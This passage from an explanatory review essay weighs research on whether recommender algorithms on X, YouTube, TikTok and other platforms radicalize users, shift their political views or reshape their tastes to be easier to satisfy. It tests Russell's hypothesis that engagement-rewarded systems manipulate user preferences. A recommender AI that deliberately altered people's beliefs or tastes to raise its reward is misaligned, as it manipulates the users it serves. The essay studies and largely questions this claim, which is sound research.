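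The survey answers are better evidence, because everyone had the same options. But the two groups had different information after seven weeks of reading different posts. Someone who has seen many posts about crime may rank it higher because she now believes there is more of it. Someone who has read repeatedly that prosecutors are trying to stop Trump's campaign may come to believe it, and object to the investigations on principles she has always held. Participants were also still using their assigned feeds when they were surveyed, so the latest posts may have been fresh in their minds.

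This distinction may matter less in politics than in music. If a feed changes someone's beliefs and she votes or chooses her friends accordingly, the consequences are real whatever we call the change. But the X experiment is less direct evidence for Russell's claim about preferences than it first appears. It shows that a feed can change political opinions. Party loyalties stayed stable, which suggests that deeper commitments were harder to change, at least over one summer.

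A stricter version would give both groups the same feed for several weeks after the experiment and then ask the same questions again. Both groups would have seen the same recent news, so any remaining difference would be harder to attribute to what happened to be on people's minds. It could still reflect things one group had learned earlier.

### Reordering hostile posts

Switching between feeds changes many things at once, including the accounts, the topics and the order of posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed just one kind of content. *Science* published the work in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

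The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser. They installed an extension that rearranged the "For you" feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. These posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

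In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones at random positions in the feed for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. The day after the experiment ended, everyone rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

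| | People in the experiment | Change in hostile posts seen | Change in warmth towards the other party (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91% | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23% | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |

The effects are small, and both confidence intervals come close to zero. Adding a few hostile posts had about as much effect as removing nearly all of them, so the effects aren't proportional to the change in the feed. This could be chance, or the added posts may have been more potent because the extension chose them from other participants' feeds to match the reader's politics. The two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes a real effect more likely. About three quarters of participants also said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have given the answers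 they thought the researchers wanted.

Passing moods might account for some of the change. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more. By the final survey there was no clear difference in emotions, but warmth towards the other party still differed. The two surveys asked about emotions in different ways, so this comparison is rough. Nobody checked whether the difference in warmth lasted beyond that first day.

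This result is compatible with that of Gauthier and colleagues, who found no change in affective polarization. They tested X's own 2023 algorithm, which changed the overall mix of posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues designed a ranking specifically to add or remove hostility. The Piccardi experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about political opponents, but it doesn't measure how much X's usual ranking has done so.

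### Six months on three platforms

A much longer experiment found an even smaller effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) also used a browser extension to change what people saw. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from a politically varied set of reliable sources.

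On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. Participants came to feel slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. The two alternatives just described had the largest effects, at a little over 0.04 standard deviations each. The extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the same change made by a platform might have a larger effect. However, the researchers found a clear change in only three of the ten main outcomes they examined.

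Adding reliable news made people less hostile, but they did no better on questions about the news. Their feelings may therefore have changed for some reason other than learning facts, although a short quiz can easily miss what people have learned. As in the X experiment, the final survey took place while the altered feeds were still running, so the results can't show how much of the effect would remain after the normal ranking returned.

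### Did the shift make users more valuable to the platform?

None of these experiments tested whether people became easier to satisfy, or whether a system changed their attitudes because it was rewarded for doing so. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but it also gave people more popular posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. This difference could explain the extra engagement even if the users hadn't changed, and the researchers didn't test for a change in users by showing both groups the same feed at the end.

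*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models how a chronological feed would redistribute users' attention among the opinion leaders they already retweet. In the model, engagement falls on average but rises in about a third of the months. The change of feed alone produces both results, which is a further reason not to treat a change in engagement as evidence that people themselves have changed.

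The results of Stray and colleagues give little support to Russell's idea that people with extreme views are more profitable. Their alternative rankings made people slightly less polarized, and daily time spent rose by 0.32 minutes on X but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. These figures again combine the effect of the new feed with any effect of the new attitudes, so they don't show whether a less hostile user is worth more or less to a platform.

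Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, gives a simpler explanation for the change in attitudes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). The algorithm promotes posts that attract engagement, which happened to be more conservative in that place and period, and the change may be a by-product. The preferences of a platform's owner could also matter. Elon Musk had bought the company by the time of the experiment, but Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016.

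*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an audit of X during the 2024 election that used 1,120 artificial accounts with different political profiles. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed left-leaning accounts over 22% more right-leaning content, and right-leaning accounts 17% less left-leaning content. A system that pushed people towards their own extreme would probably give left-leaning users more left-wing posts. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the recommender polarized users by showing them the opposing side, but it did this to both camps, whereas X showed right-leaning accounts less of the other side. A general tilt to the right explains the audit better than either strategy. The audit doesn't perfectly match findings from real users, since Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted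 activists from each user's own side most strongly.

Hostile posts may not be especially good for engagement. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Adding or removing hostile posts also made no clear difference to how often people shared or liked posts, or to how long they spent on X, though a larger study might detect one.

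Rewarding engagement can still have political effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking that combined personalization with a reward for engagement increased audience polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. But a ranking designed only to get each person's next click would produce the same result. A platform could test Russell's explanation by training one ranking on the next response and another on engagement over several months, using the same pool of posts, and surveying the users of both. The reward for later engagement would be a plausible cause if opinions changed more under the second ranking and the people whose opinions had changed then engaged more with a standard feed.

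## Does YouTube's recommender lead viewers to more extreme videos and views?

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube may be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". In her account, videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, Hillary Clinton videos led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She thought the recommender reinforced people's preferences, and that these stronger preferences then led to more extreme recommendations. This resembles Russell's political example, though even a myopic system could produce such a loop.

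*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In a "filter bubble", YouTube recommends videos that resemble what the viewer already watches. In a "rabbit hole", the recommendations also become more extreme over time. Someone who watches moderate conservative news and is recommended only more of it is in a filter bubble but not a rabbit hole. Either pattern could occur in the videos people watch without changing their opinions.

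### The early audits

In an audit, researchers record what a recommender suggests, often to automated accounts. An influential 2020 audit by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and co-authors covered more than 330,000 videos on 349 channels and nearly 6 million people who commented on them. According to Liu and colleagues, people who commented on the milder "alt-lite" and "intellectual dark web" channels were more likely to comment later on the more extreme "alt-right" ones. YouTube often recommended alt-right channels to people viewing the milder ones, but the audit found no direct recommendations from mainstream news to the alt-right. Comments can't show whether recommendations led these people to the alt-right channels or whether they were already looking for more extreme material.

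Most other early studies agreed. *Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, covers seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender. One found that viewers could get from videos made to counter extremism to extremist videos within two clicks.

YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and claimed that watch time from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation then fell by half. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody had independently checked such claims against behavioural data. Researchers can't recreate the old recommender, so later studies can't settle whether Tufekci was right in 2018.

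For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 automated accounts, each on 100 videos from one of five political categories. They rated a video's slant as $(R-L)/(R+L)$, where $R$ and $L$ are the numbers of well-known right-wing and left-wing figures followed by the Twitter users who shared the video. The scale runs from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). After training, each account followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 videos.

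The accounts' recommendations showed clear filter bubbles. The top video on the home page was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left-wing for 58% of the very-left ones. The evidence for rabbit holes was weaker. Very-right accounts got 37% more very-right recommendations by the end of the trail, but the average slant of those videos rose only from +0.77 to +0.79. Very-left accounts got no such increase in very-left recommendations, whose average slant went from −0.75 to −0.79. The share of recommendations from channels on published lists of conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels rose from 1.2% at the start to 2.5% by the tenth video. About 36% of the accounts were recommended at least one of these channels, though the lists are broad and include categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative".

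*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022) reports a similar pattern for real people who used a fixed rule to choose which recommendations to follow. Liberals and conservatives got slightly different videos, and the difference grew as they followed more recommendations, but there was no evidence that many of them reached extreme content.

### What an account without tastes can't show

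An automated account that always plays the next suggestion has no tastes, so what it watches depends on the recommender and the history researchers gave it. An audit using such an account can measure what YouTube would recommend to someone with that history, but not how much the recommender changes what a person watches, because that requires knowing what the person would have watched otherwise.

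Suppose an audit account with a far-right history follows YouTube's recommendations, and 20% of the videos it plays are far-right. A real viewer with the same history, relying on searches, subscriptions and links from other sites, might watch 40% far-right videos. Another, who is losing interest, might watch 5%. Following the recommendations would make the first viewer's viewing more moderate and the second's more extreme, but the audit result would be 20% in either case.

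Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on which recommendations real users click. People who skip extreme suggestions, as some simulated users do in Horta Ribeiro's later work on amplification, may never see the videos that an account reaches by following recommendations. Records of real browsing show what people played, but not what YouTube offered them or what they would have played without those recommendations.

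### Bots that copy a real viewer

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to supply the missing comparison by making some bots imitate real people. Horta Ribeiro was one of the researchers. They drew on a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the Nielsen company tracks, and selected 125 viewing histories. Of these, 32 contained almost only centrist news, and 93 came from the roughly 1% of histories with heavy far-right viewing. For each history, the experiment went as follows:

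1. Four bots logged in to YouTube and played the same 60 videos that the person had watched, in the same order. YouTube then had the same information about all four.
2. One bot, the control, went on to play the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched.
3. The other three stopped copying and followed a rule for 60 videos. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the home page.
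4. The researchers compared the partisanship of what the control watched with that of what each rule-following bot watched.

On average, the rule-following bots ended up with less partisan videos than the control, the opposite of what we would expect if YouTube's recommendations were more extreme than people's own choices. The gap was small for people with centrist histories and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.047 for the home page, on a scale where the standard deviation between videos is 0.08. Each additional far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 more would widen it by about 0.05. The gap didn't change over the course of the trail, which is evidence against a rabbit hole effect. A further experiment with heavy far-left viewers gave similar results.

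Earlier research had found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession watch more of them afterwards, perhaps because the recommender overreacts. But after such a burst, real viewers generally went on to watch more partisan videos than the bots with the same history, so the increase seems to have come from the viewers' own choices.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how long a partisan viewing history continues to affect YouTube's recommendations. Bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos, then switched to copying a centrist. Within roughly 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The home page changed more slowly and still contained a few far-right videos after 90. Lengthening the far-right history to 120 videos slowed the change on the home page but not in the sidebar. A viewer who loses interest in far-right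 videos can therefore get away from them fairly quickly, at least if she watches something else.

The researchers conclude that users' preferences mainly determine what they watch and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating role. But the control bot copies the viewing of someone who had YouTube's recommender on. Suppose a user finds 50 videos through searches and links, 30 of them far-right, and chooses another 50 from her recommendations, 20 of them far-right. Half of her viewing is far-right. A bot that clicks on her recommendations at random might get only 20% far-right videos, which would make the recommender look moderating. But if she wouldn't have watched anything else instead, the recommender raised her far-right viewing from 30 videos to 50. The experiment shows only that relying entirely on recommendations leads to more moderate viewing than these people's actual habits.

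It also can't show whether recommendations change what people want. Bots have no preferences to change, and the people they copied may have formed theirs partly through years of recommendations. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers.

### A video site built for the experiment

Liu and colleagues tested people, whose opinions can change. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and adapted its recommendations from YouTube's own. In three studies, they recruited 7,851 Americans, who answered a survey and about a week later used the site. Each person watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, picking from four recommendations each time. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two algorithms:

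- The balanced algorithm always offered two liberal and two conservative videos.
- The slanted algorithm offered three videos from the same side as the last one and one from the other side.

Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, while moderates began with one from a randomly chosen side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and everyone then took another survey.

The slant changed what people watched. Conservatives chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often with the slanted algorithm than with the balanced one, while liberals chose them 6 points more often. If people had picked at random from the recommendations, the difference would have been about 12 points, so the change in recommendations is enough to explain both results.

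Opinions changed much less, if at all. The researchers combined answers about each policy into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The studies were large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. An effect of 0.04 equals 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question. Most comparisons showed no clear effect. The two exceptions were in the third study, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Neither effect appeared in the second study, which covered the same topic with a different pool of participants.

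Comparing viewers who started with different videos helps check whether the site could persuade anyone at all. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. Some estimates of this effect were two or three times the smallest effect of the algorithm that the studies could reliably detect.

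The balanced algorithm also gave moderates the same mix of options whichever video they had started with, so their later choices are a rough test of whether the first video changed their preferences. Those who had started with a conservative video were no more or less likely to choose liberal videos afterwards. The test is weak because a single video is unlikely to change anyone's taste much.

A fourth study tested the "rabbit hole" effect by showing another 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions. Liu and colleagues had to construct the sequences themselves because the videos YouTube recommended alongside extreme ones tended to be slightly more moderate.

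### From 23 minutes to several years

Liu and colleagues accept that a 23-minute session can't show what YouTube does to people over years. How much this matters depends on whether small effects last. The studies would probably have missed an effect of 0.01 on the opinion index. If someone had one such session a week and the effects were permanent, she would move by 0.52 in a year, which is more than half the scale. If half of the accumulated effect wore off each week, she would never move by more than 0.02. The researchers surveyed participants in the first two studies again about a week after the session, but they didn't analyse the answers because they had found no substantial immediate effects (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the paper).

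To defend their design, Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the journal that published their work. The median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of those experiments changed people's attitudes. The researchers also cite a longer experiment with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. However, the experiment on X found a shift in political opinions after seven weeks, so a result from a single session is weak evidence about the effects of longer use.

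Averages could also hide a large effect on a few susceptible people. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but they can't rule out a small vulnerable group. For ethical reasons, they also avoided topics such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, which are prominent in accounts of radicalization. People may be easier to persuade on subjects where they have no settled opinion.

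### Who watches extreme channels

If recommendations were converting ordinary viewers in large numbers, extreme channels should have many viewers who did not already sympathize with them. Chen and colleagues looked for such viewers in the second half of 2020, using a browser extension that recorded which videos 1,181 Americans watched and which ones YouTube recommended to them. They used experts' classifications to identify "extremist" channels and a milder "alternative" group.

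Only 6.1% of participants watched any extremist video, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. Many of these viewers already held related views. In late 2018, 851 participants had answered questions about hostile sexism. The researchers' model predicts that someone with the lowest score would spend 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels and someone with the highest would spend 383, though the margin of error on the higher figure is very wide. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos. About half of the visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, for example through links on other social media.

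Chen and colleagues also counted rabbit holes directly, using four conditions that they applied one after another:

| Condition added at each step | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
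| The viewer didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Such events were rare, but 3% of YouTube's American users would still be several million people. The true figure may be higher, because the extension didn't record viewing on phones.

These data can't establish that the viewers' attitudes came first. Viewers answered the questions about sexism in late 2018, by which time many could have been using YouTube for years, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its recommendations may have increased their resentment before then. Subscriptions raise the same problem as the accounts people follow on X. If a recommendation in 2017 led someone to subscribe to an extremist channel, everything she watched there in 2020 still counts as her own choice.

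The recommender could also strengthen the views of people who already watch these channels. When participants watched an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it were other extremist videos. In the University of Exeter's *Subscriptions drive views of extremist videos on YouTube, study shows*, Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, warns that YouTube still hosts this material for free and funnels it to subscribers. If interest grows with exposure, as in the model by Jiang and colleagues, those subscribers would be most affected. Testing this would require measuring their attitudes repeatedly while randomly varying how much of the material YouTube recommends to them.

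### YouTube Shorts

Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief videos, plays one clip after another, so viewers choose less of what they watch than on the main site. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) reports an audit that started from clips about the South China Sea and a Taiwanese election. The recommendations became much less relevant to these topics after the first step and moved towards entertainment. Watching clips for longer made the drift more sustained. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, compared still frames from the clips and generated captions, and also found that recommendations drifted from the original topic.

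A feed that replaces politics with entertainment does the opposite of what Tufekci described. But the audit that began with the South China Sea and Taiwan didn't compare politically engaged accounts with neutral ones, so a committed partisan might get a very different feed. An audit also can't detect a change in opinion. The closest evidence on that is the fourth study by Liu and colleagues, which used fixed sequences that they liken to Shorts, but it covered only one issue in one sitting.

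## Do users become more predictable or easier to satisfy?

Russell's account also needs changes in taste to make users easier to satisfy, which the experiments on X and YouTube did not test.

### Separating the user from the system

A platform's predictions normally improve with time, even if its users stay the same. Let $p$ be the true probability that a viewer clicks on a video and $q$ the system's prediction. If the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a click, 0 otherwise), its expected value is

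$$p(1-p)+(p-q)^2$$

The first term comes from the randomness of her choices, and the second from errors in the system's estimates of her click rates. Suppose she clicks on 90% of chess videos and 10% of cooking videos, and a new system predicts 50% for both. Its expected error is 0.25 per video. Once it has learned both rates, the error falls to 0.09, although she is just as predictable as before.

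She becomes more predictable only if the first term falls. Researchers could detect this by training a new model of the same design at each date, using the same number of her choices from the same menu. Reusing the old model would be misleading. If she switched to clicking on 99% of cooking videos and 1% of chess videos, her choices would be less random, but the old model's error would rise from 0.09 to about 0.80.

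Researchers could also calculate the entropy of her choices from a fixed menu. If she picks four topics 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, her entropy is 1.28. If she later picks one of them 85% of the time and the others 5% each, it falls to 0.59.

Users can become easier to satisfy but harder to predict. If a viewer goes from clicking on 10% of all videos to clicking on 50%, the platform gets five times as many clicks, but the random part of the squared error in predicting each click rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

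Measuring engagement with random videos isn't enough to show whether users have become easier to satisfy either. Suppose a viewer clicks on 30% of videos on any topic, then comes to love chess and clicks on 90% of chess videos but only 20% of the rest. If a tenth of all videos are about chess, her click rate on random videos falls to 27%, but a system with data on her tastes can get 90% by showing her only chess. A better test would give a standard recommender the same small amount of data about each person, let it choose from the same catalogue, and count how many of its choices each person watches.

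Published measures of predictability seldom meet these conditions. A common method, borrowed from studies of where people travel, calculates the entropy of a person's history and converts it into an upper limit on how accurately any algorithm could predict her next choice. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, explains that travellers choose among hundreds of places, whereas a recommender may have hundreds of millions of items. The traditional calculation often puts the limit above 50% even for highly random histories. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) cites research in which shoppers were less predictable in the short run than in the long run, but this difference between timescales doesn't mean that they became more predictable.

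### Are people with extreme views more predictable?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of Russell's premise that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on. The closest evidence comes from an experiment designed for a different purpose, reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. For each of four controversial topics, 432 Americans rated their position on a five-point scale from strongly left to strongly right. They then saw ten articles about one event in random order, two from each of five political stances, and clicked on exactly one.

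A participant choosing at random would pick an article matching her own stance 20% of the time. Centrists did so about twice that often, and people with extreme views about 1.5 times that often. By this measure centrists were the most predictable group, although Russell found it hard to imagine what would reliably attract them.

However, the comparison is not a fair test of his premise. Participants saw each article's title and a label of left, centre or right. An extreme-left reader who always chose something labelled "left" would have had four articles to choose from, only two of which matched her exact stance. She would have scored 50% on average, whereas a centrist who always chose "centre" would have scored 100%. People with extreme views might therefore be quite predictable in which side they choose.

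Participants with extreme views did react more to what they read. After clicking, about half of them said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of the others. A platform that rewards likes and shares could therefore get more of both from them, even if their clicks were no easier to predict. These reactions also pushed extreme articles up the list, which helps explain why a personalized ranking that rewarded engagement led left- and right-leaning participants to click on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often. That increase did not require anyone to become more predictable.

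Researchers could quickly run a proper test of Russell's premise by offering people across the political spectrum the same menus, including the option of clicking on nothing, and fitting the same model to an equal number of choices from each person. If he is right, the model should predict new choices most accurately for people with extreme views.

### Barrier-to-Exit on Amazon

A recommender could also make people more predictable by making it harder for them to leave an old interest. Rakova and Chowdhury's *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) proposed a measure of this called Barrier-to-Exit, meant to capture how much effort a user must make before the system detects that her preferences have changed. Rystrøm's *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

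The calculation starts with a reader's score for a category in each period:

$$c=\sum_j m_j r_j$$

where $r_j$ is her star rating of book $j$ and $m_j$ is the book's relevance to the category, from 0 to 1. Two four-star thrillers with a relevance of 1 and a five-star biography with a relevance of 0.2 give her a thriller score of 9. Rystrøm set thresholds two standard deviations above and below her recent average. She counts as having changed her preference if her score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, and her Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between. If she passes through scores of 9, 7 and 5 on the way down, it is 21. If she passes through only 7, it is 7.

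After adjusting for how many books people rated during each change, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over twenty years. The analysis covered just over 50,000 of roughly 15 million users. It excluded everyone with 20 or fewer ratings, and the measure is defined only for people whose scores crossed both thresholds. Rystrøm warns that the result applies to these very active raters, not to Amazon's customers in general, and says the study does not provide a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

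Measuring only people who changed also creates a problem for the trend. If Amazon had made it impossible for some readers to leave a genre, they would have no Barrier-to-Exit and would be missing from the data. The measure also doesn't include what Amazon recommended. Amazon's recommender probably learns more from purchases and browsing than from ratings, which people write partly to help other shoppers. The barrier is a sum of ratings, so it would rise if customers just gave higher ratings.

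Even a real increase in the barrier wouldn't show that readers became easier to satisfy. If Amazon keeps recommending thrillers to someone who has tired of them, she may have a high barrier and buy fewer books.

### Information cocoons

In *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2022) followed 569,975 people from the day they registered on the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, 1 January 2021. They use "information cocoon" to mean watching very similar content, whatever the cause. For two months, the videos people watched became more varied. After that, variety mostly fell, though the most active users continued to spread their viewing about as evenly over categories as before. People also watched a narrower range of videos than the app showed them, so their own choices added to the narrowing.

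Li and colleagues found almost no relation between how narrow a user's viewing was and the share of offered videos they watched (a correlation of −0.05 across users). If narrow tastes made people easier to satisfy, those with the narrowest viewing should have watched a larger share. Day-to-day changes in a user's share were also mostly unrelated to how varied their viewing was. These are only correlations, and the share watched also depends on the quality of the recommendations, but they give no sign that people with narrow viewing are easier to satisfy.

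In a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jinghua Piao, who worked on that study, and co-authors modelled how cocoons form. According to Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?*, the system offers people more of what they have already seen, and their positive feedback strengthens this tendency. Negative feedback, such as a thumbs-down, and random exploration work against it. Depending on the balance between these forces, the model ends up in a diverse state, a partial cocoon or a deep cocoon. It predicts critical transitions between these states, where a small change in the balance can have a large effect.

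The data behind the model came from a video platform and Microsoft News. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*, the entropy of what people consumed fell for more than 57% of active users after a year. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about half of users would end the year with lower entropy if everyone's entropy fluctuated at random. *Understanding the Dynamics of Information Cocoons on Social Media Platforms* (2025) reports that a similar share, 55.7% of 118,386 new users, entered a cocoon within a year. It concludes that users' own selection mattered more than the algorithm.

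In *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018), the average entropy of 1,037 readers' topics fell from 0.718 to 0.619 between early June and mid-July. But the news also changed in those weeks, and there may have been fewer topics to read about.

Heavy users seem to narrow less than light ones. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) tracked people for a week and found that narrowing increased only among those who watched fewer than three videos a day. The 2025 study of new users also found that less active people were more susceptible to narrowing. If narrow tastes produced more engagement, one would expect heavy users to narrow more. However, heavy users may look more varied just because they watch more videos.

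Users are less clearly in a cocoon when their viewing is tracked over a longer period. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) finds that TikTok users may watch a narrow set of topics in one session, but that these topics change, so their long-term viewing is much broader. A system could therefore predict a user's next video quite well but predict poorly what she will watch in six months. TikTok also recommended less popular videos over time, while users spent longer on the app. This is what we would expect if the system was learning about niche interests they already had.

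*PersonaAct* (2026) shows that a feed can narrow without any change in the user. Its simulated users each followed a fixed persona, but the Chinese platform Bilibili showed them a smaller variety of videos over time. The researchers also reversed personas after platforms had adapted to them, and how far the recommendations then changed depended on both the platform and the persona.

### Boredom, skipping and leaving

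People can spend more time on an app without being more satisfied by each video. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) examined the histories of 347 TikTok users, covering 9.2 million video views. Over the users' first 120 days, their daily average rose from 107 videos to more than 200, but the share they watched to the end stayed at around 45%.

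Users should finish more videos if they become easier to satisfy or if the system learns their tastes better, so it is surprising that the share they finished stayed flat. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that TikTok may prioritize time spent and likes over finished videos, or that it may include videos people are likely to skip as a way to keep them interested in the long run. Netflix's updates also did not clearly improve how well the average title matched its viewer.

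At the start, participants liked 6% of the videos they saw from accounts they didn't follow, and after 120 days they liked 12%. They may have enjoyed the videos more, but they may also have learned to use likes to steer their recommendations, as some participants in Cen and colleagues' study did.

Too much of the same thing can make people harder to satisfy. *CIRS* (2022) proposes a recommender designed to avoid filter bubbles. It treats overexposure to similar items as the main symptom of these bubbles and warns that it can harm satisfaction. Knight makes a similar assumption in a model of music listening. Some people respond by leaving. Zannettou and colleagues cite research in which Chinese users who had quit TikTok gave low-quality content and fear of addiction as reasons.

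A platform's users can also look easier to satisfy because less satisfied users have left, even if nobody has changed. Suppose 50 people watch 60% of their recommendations and another 50 watch 30%, for an average of 45%. If half of the second group leaves, the average among those who remain rises to 50%. Any study limited to current users, including one based on donated histories, is likely to miss some of the users the recommender served worst.

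### An experiment that would settle the question

A platform could run the test on consenting new users, who have not yet adapted to its recommender. It would randomly assign each of them to one of three feeds for a year:

- a long-horizon recommender, trained on engagement over many months
- a myopic recommender with the same design and catalogue, trained only on the next response
- a random selection from the catalogue, to estimate how tastes would change without personalization

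A year is long enough to capture the narrowing that began on Kuaishou after two months. Engineers would have to keep the designs and training rules fixed during that year, because choosing between versions based on user retention could bring back the incentive that myopic training removes.

Everyone, including people who had stopped using the app, would attend a paid test session at the start and after three, six and twelve months. They would first choose from menus of unfamiliar videos with short previews. All three groups would see the same menus on each date, and the platform would promise that their choices wouldn't affect their feeds. A standard recommender, built from other people's data, would then use only these choices to pick 20 videos for each person from a shared catalogue.

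The main outcome would be the share of the 20 videos that each participant watched at least halfway. The researchers could also use the menu choices to compare entropy and prediction error between groups. If the shares had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a standard test would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect a difference of one percentage point between the groups' averages.

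| Result after a year | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| All three groups score about the same | Personalization did not make users easier to satisfy |
| Both personalized groups score higher than the random group, by the same amount | Users became easier to satisfy, but not because the system was rewarded for later engagement |
| The long-horizon group scores higher than both others | Rewarding later engagement made users easier to satisfy |
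| Both personalized groups score lower than the random group | Personalization made users harder to satisfy, perhaps through boredom |

Even with previews, a high score could partly reflect knowledge rather than taste. The platform could then give everyone the same feed for two months and repeat the session, to check that the difference wasn't a temporary effect of recent viewing.

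## Do creators reshape content, and through it taste, to suit the algorithm?

The three groups in that experiment would share one catalogue, as the two groups of Netflix subscribers did in the holdback experiment. But the people who make the items in a catalogue can see which ones do well. If musicians cut their introductions because a streaming service favours songs that start quickly, everyone hears shorter introductions, including the control group, so an experiment that only compares users will not detect the change.

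A recommender could therefore change taste indirectly, in three steps:

1. The platform's rules give more exposure or money to items with a certain feature.
2. Creators supply more items with that feature.
3. Audiences, who now meet such items everywhere, come to prefer them.

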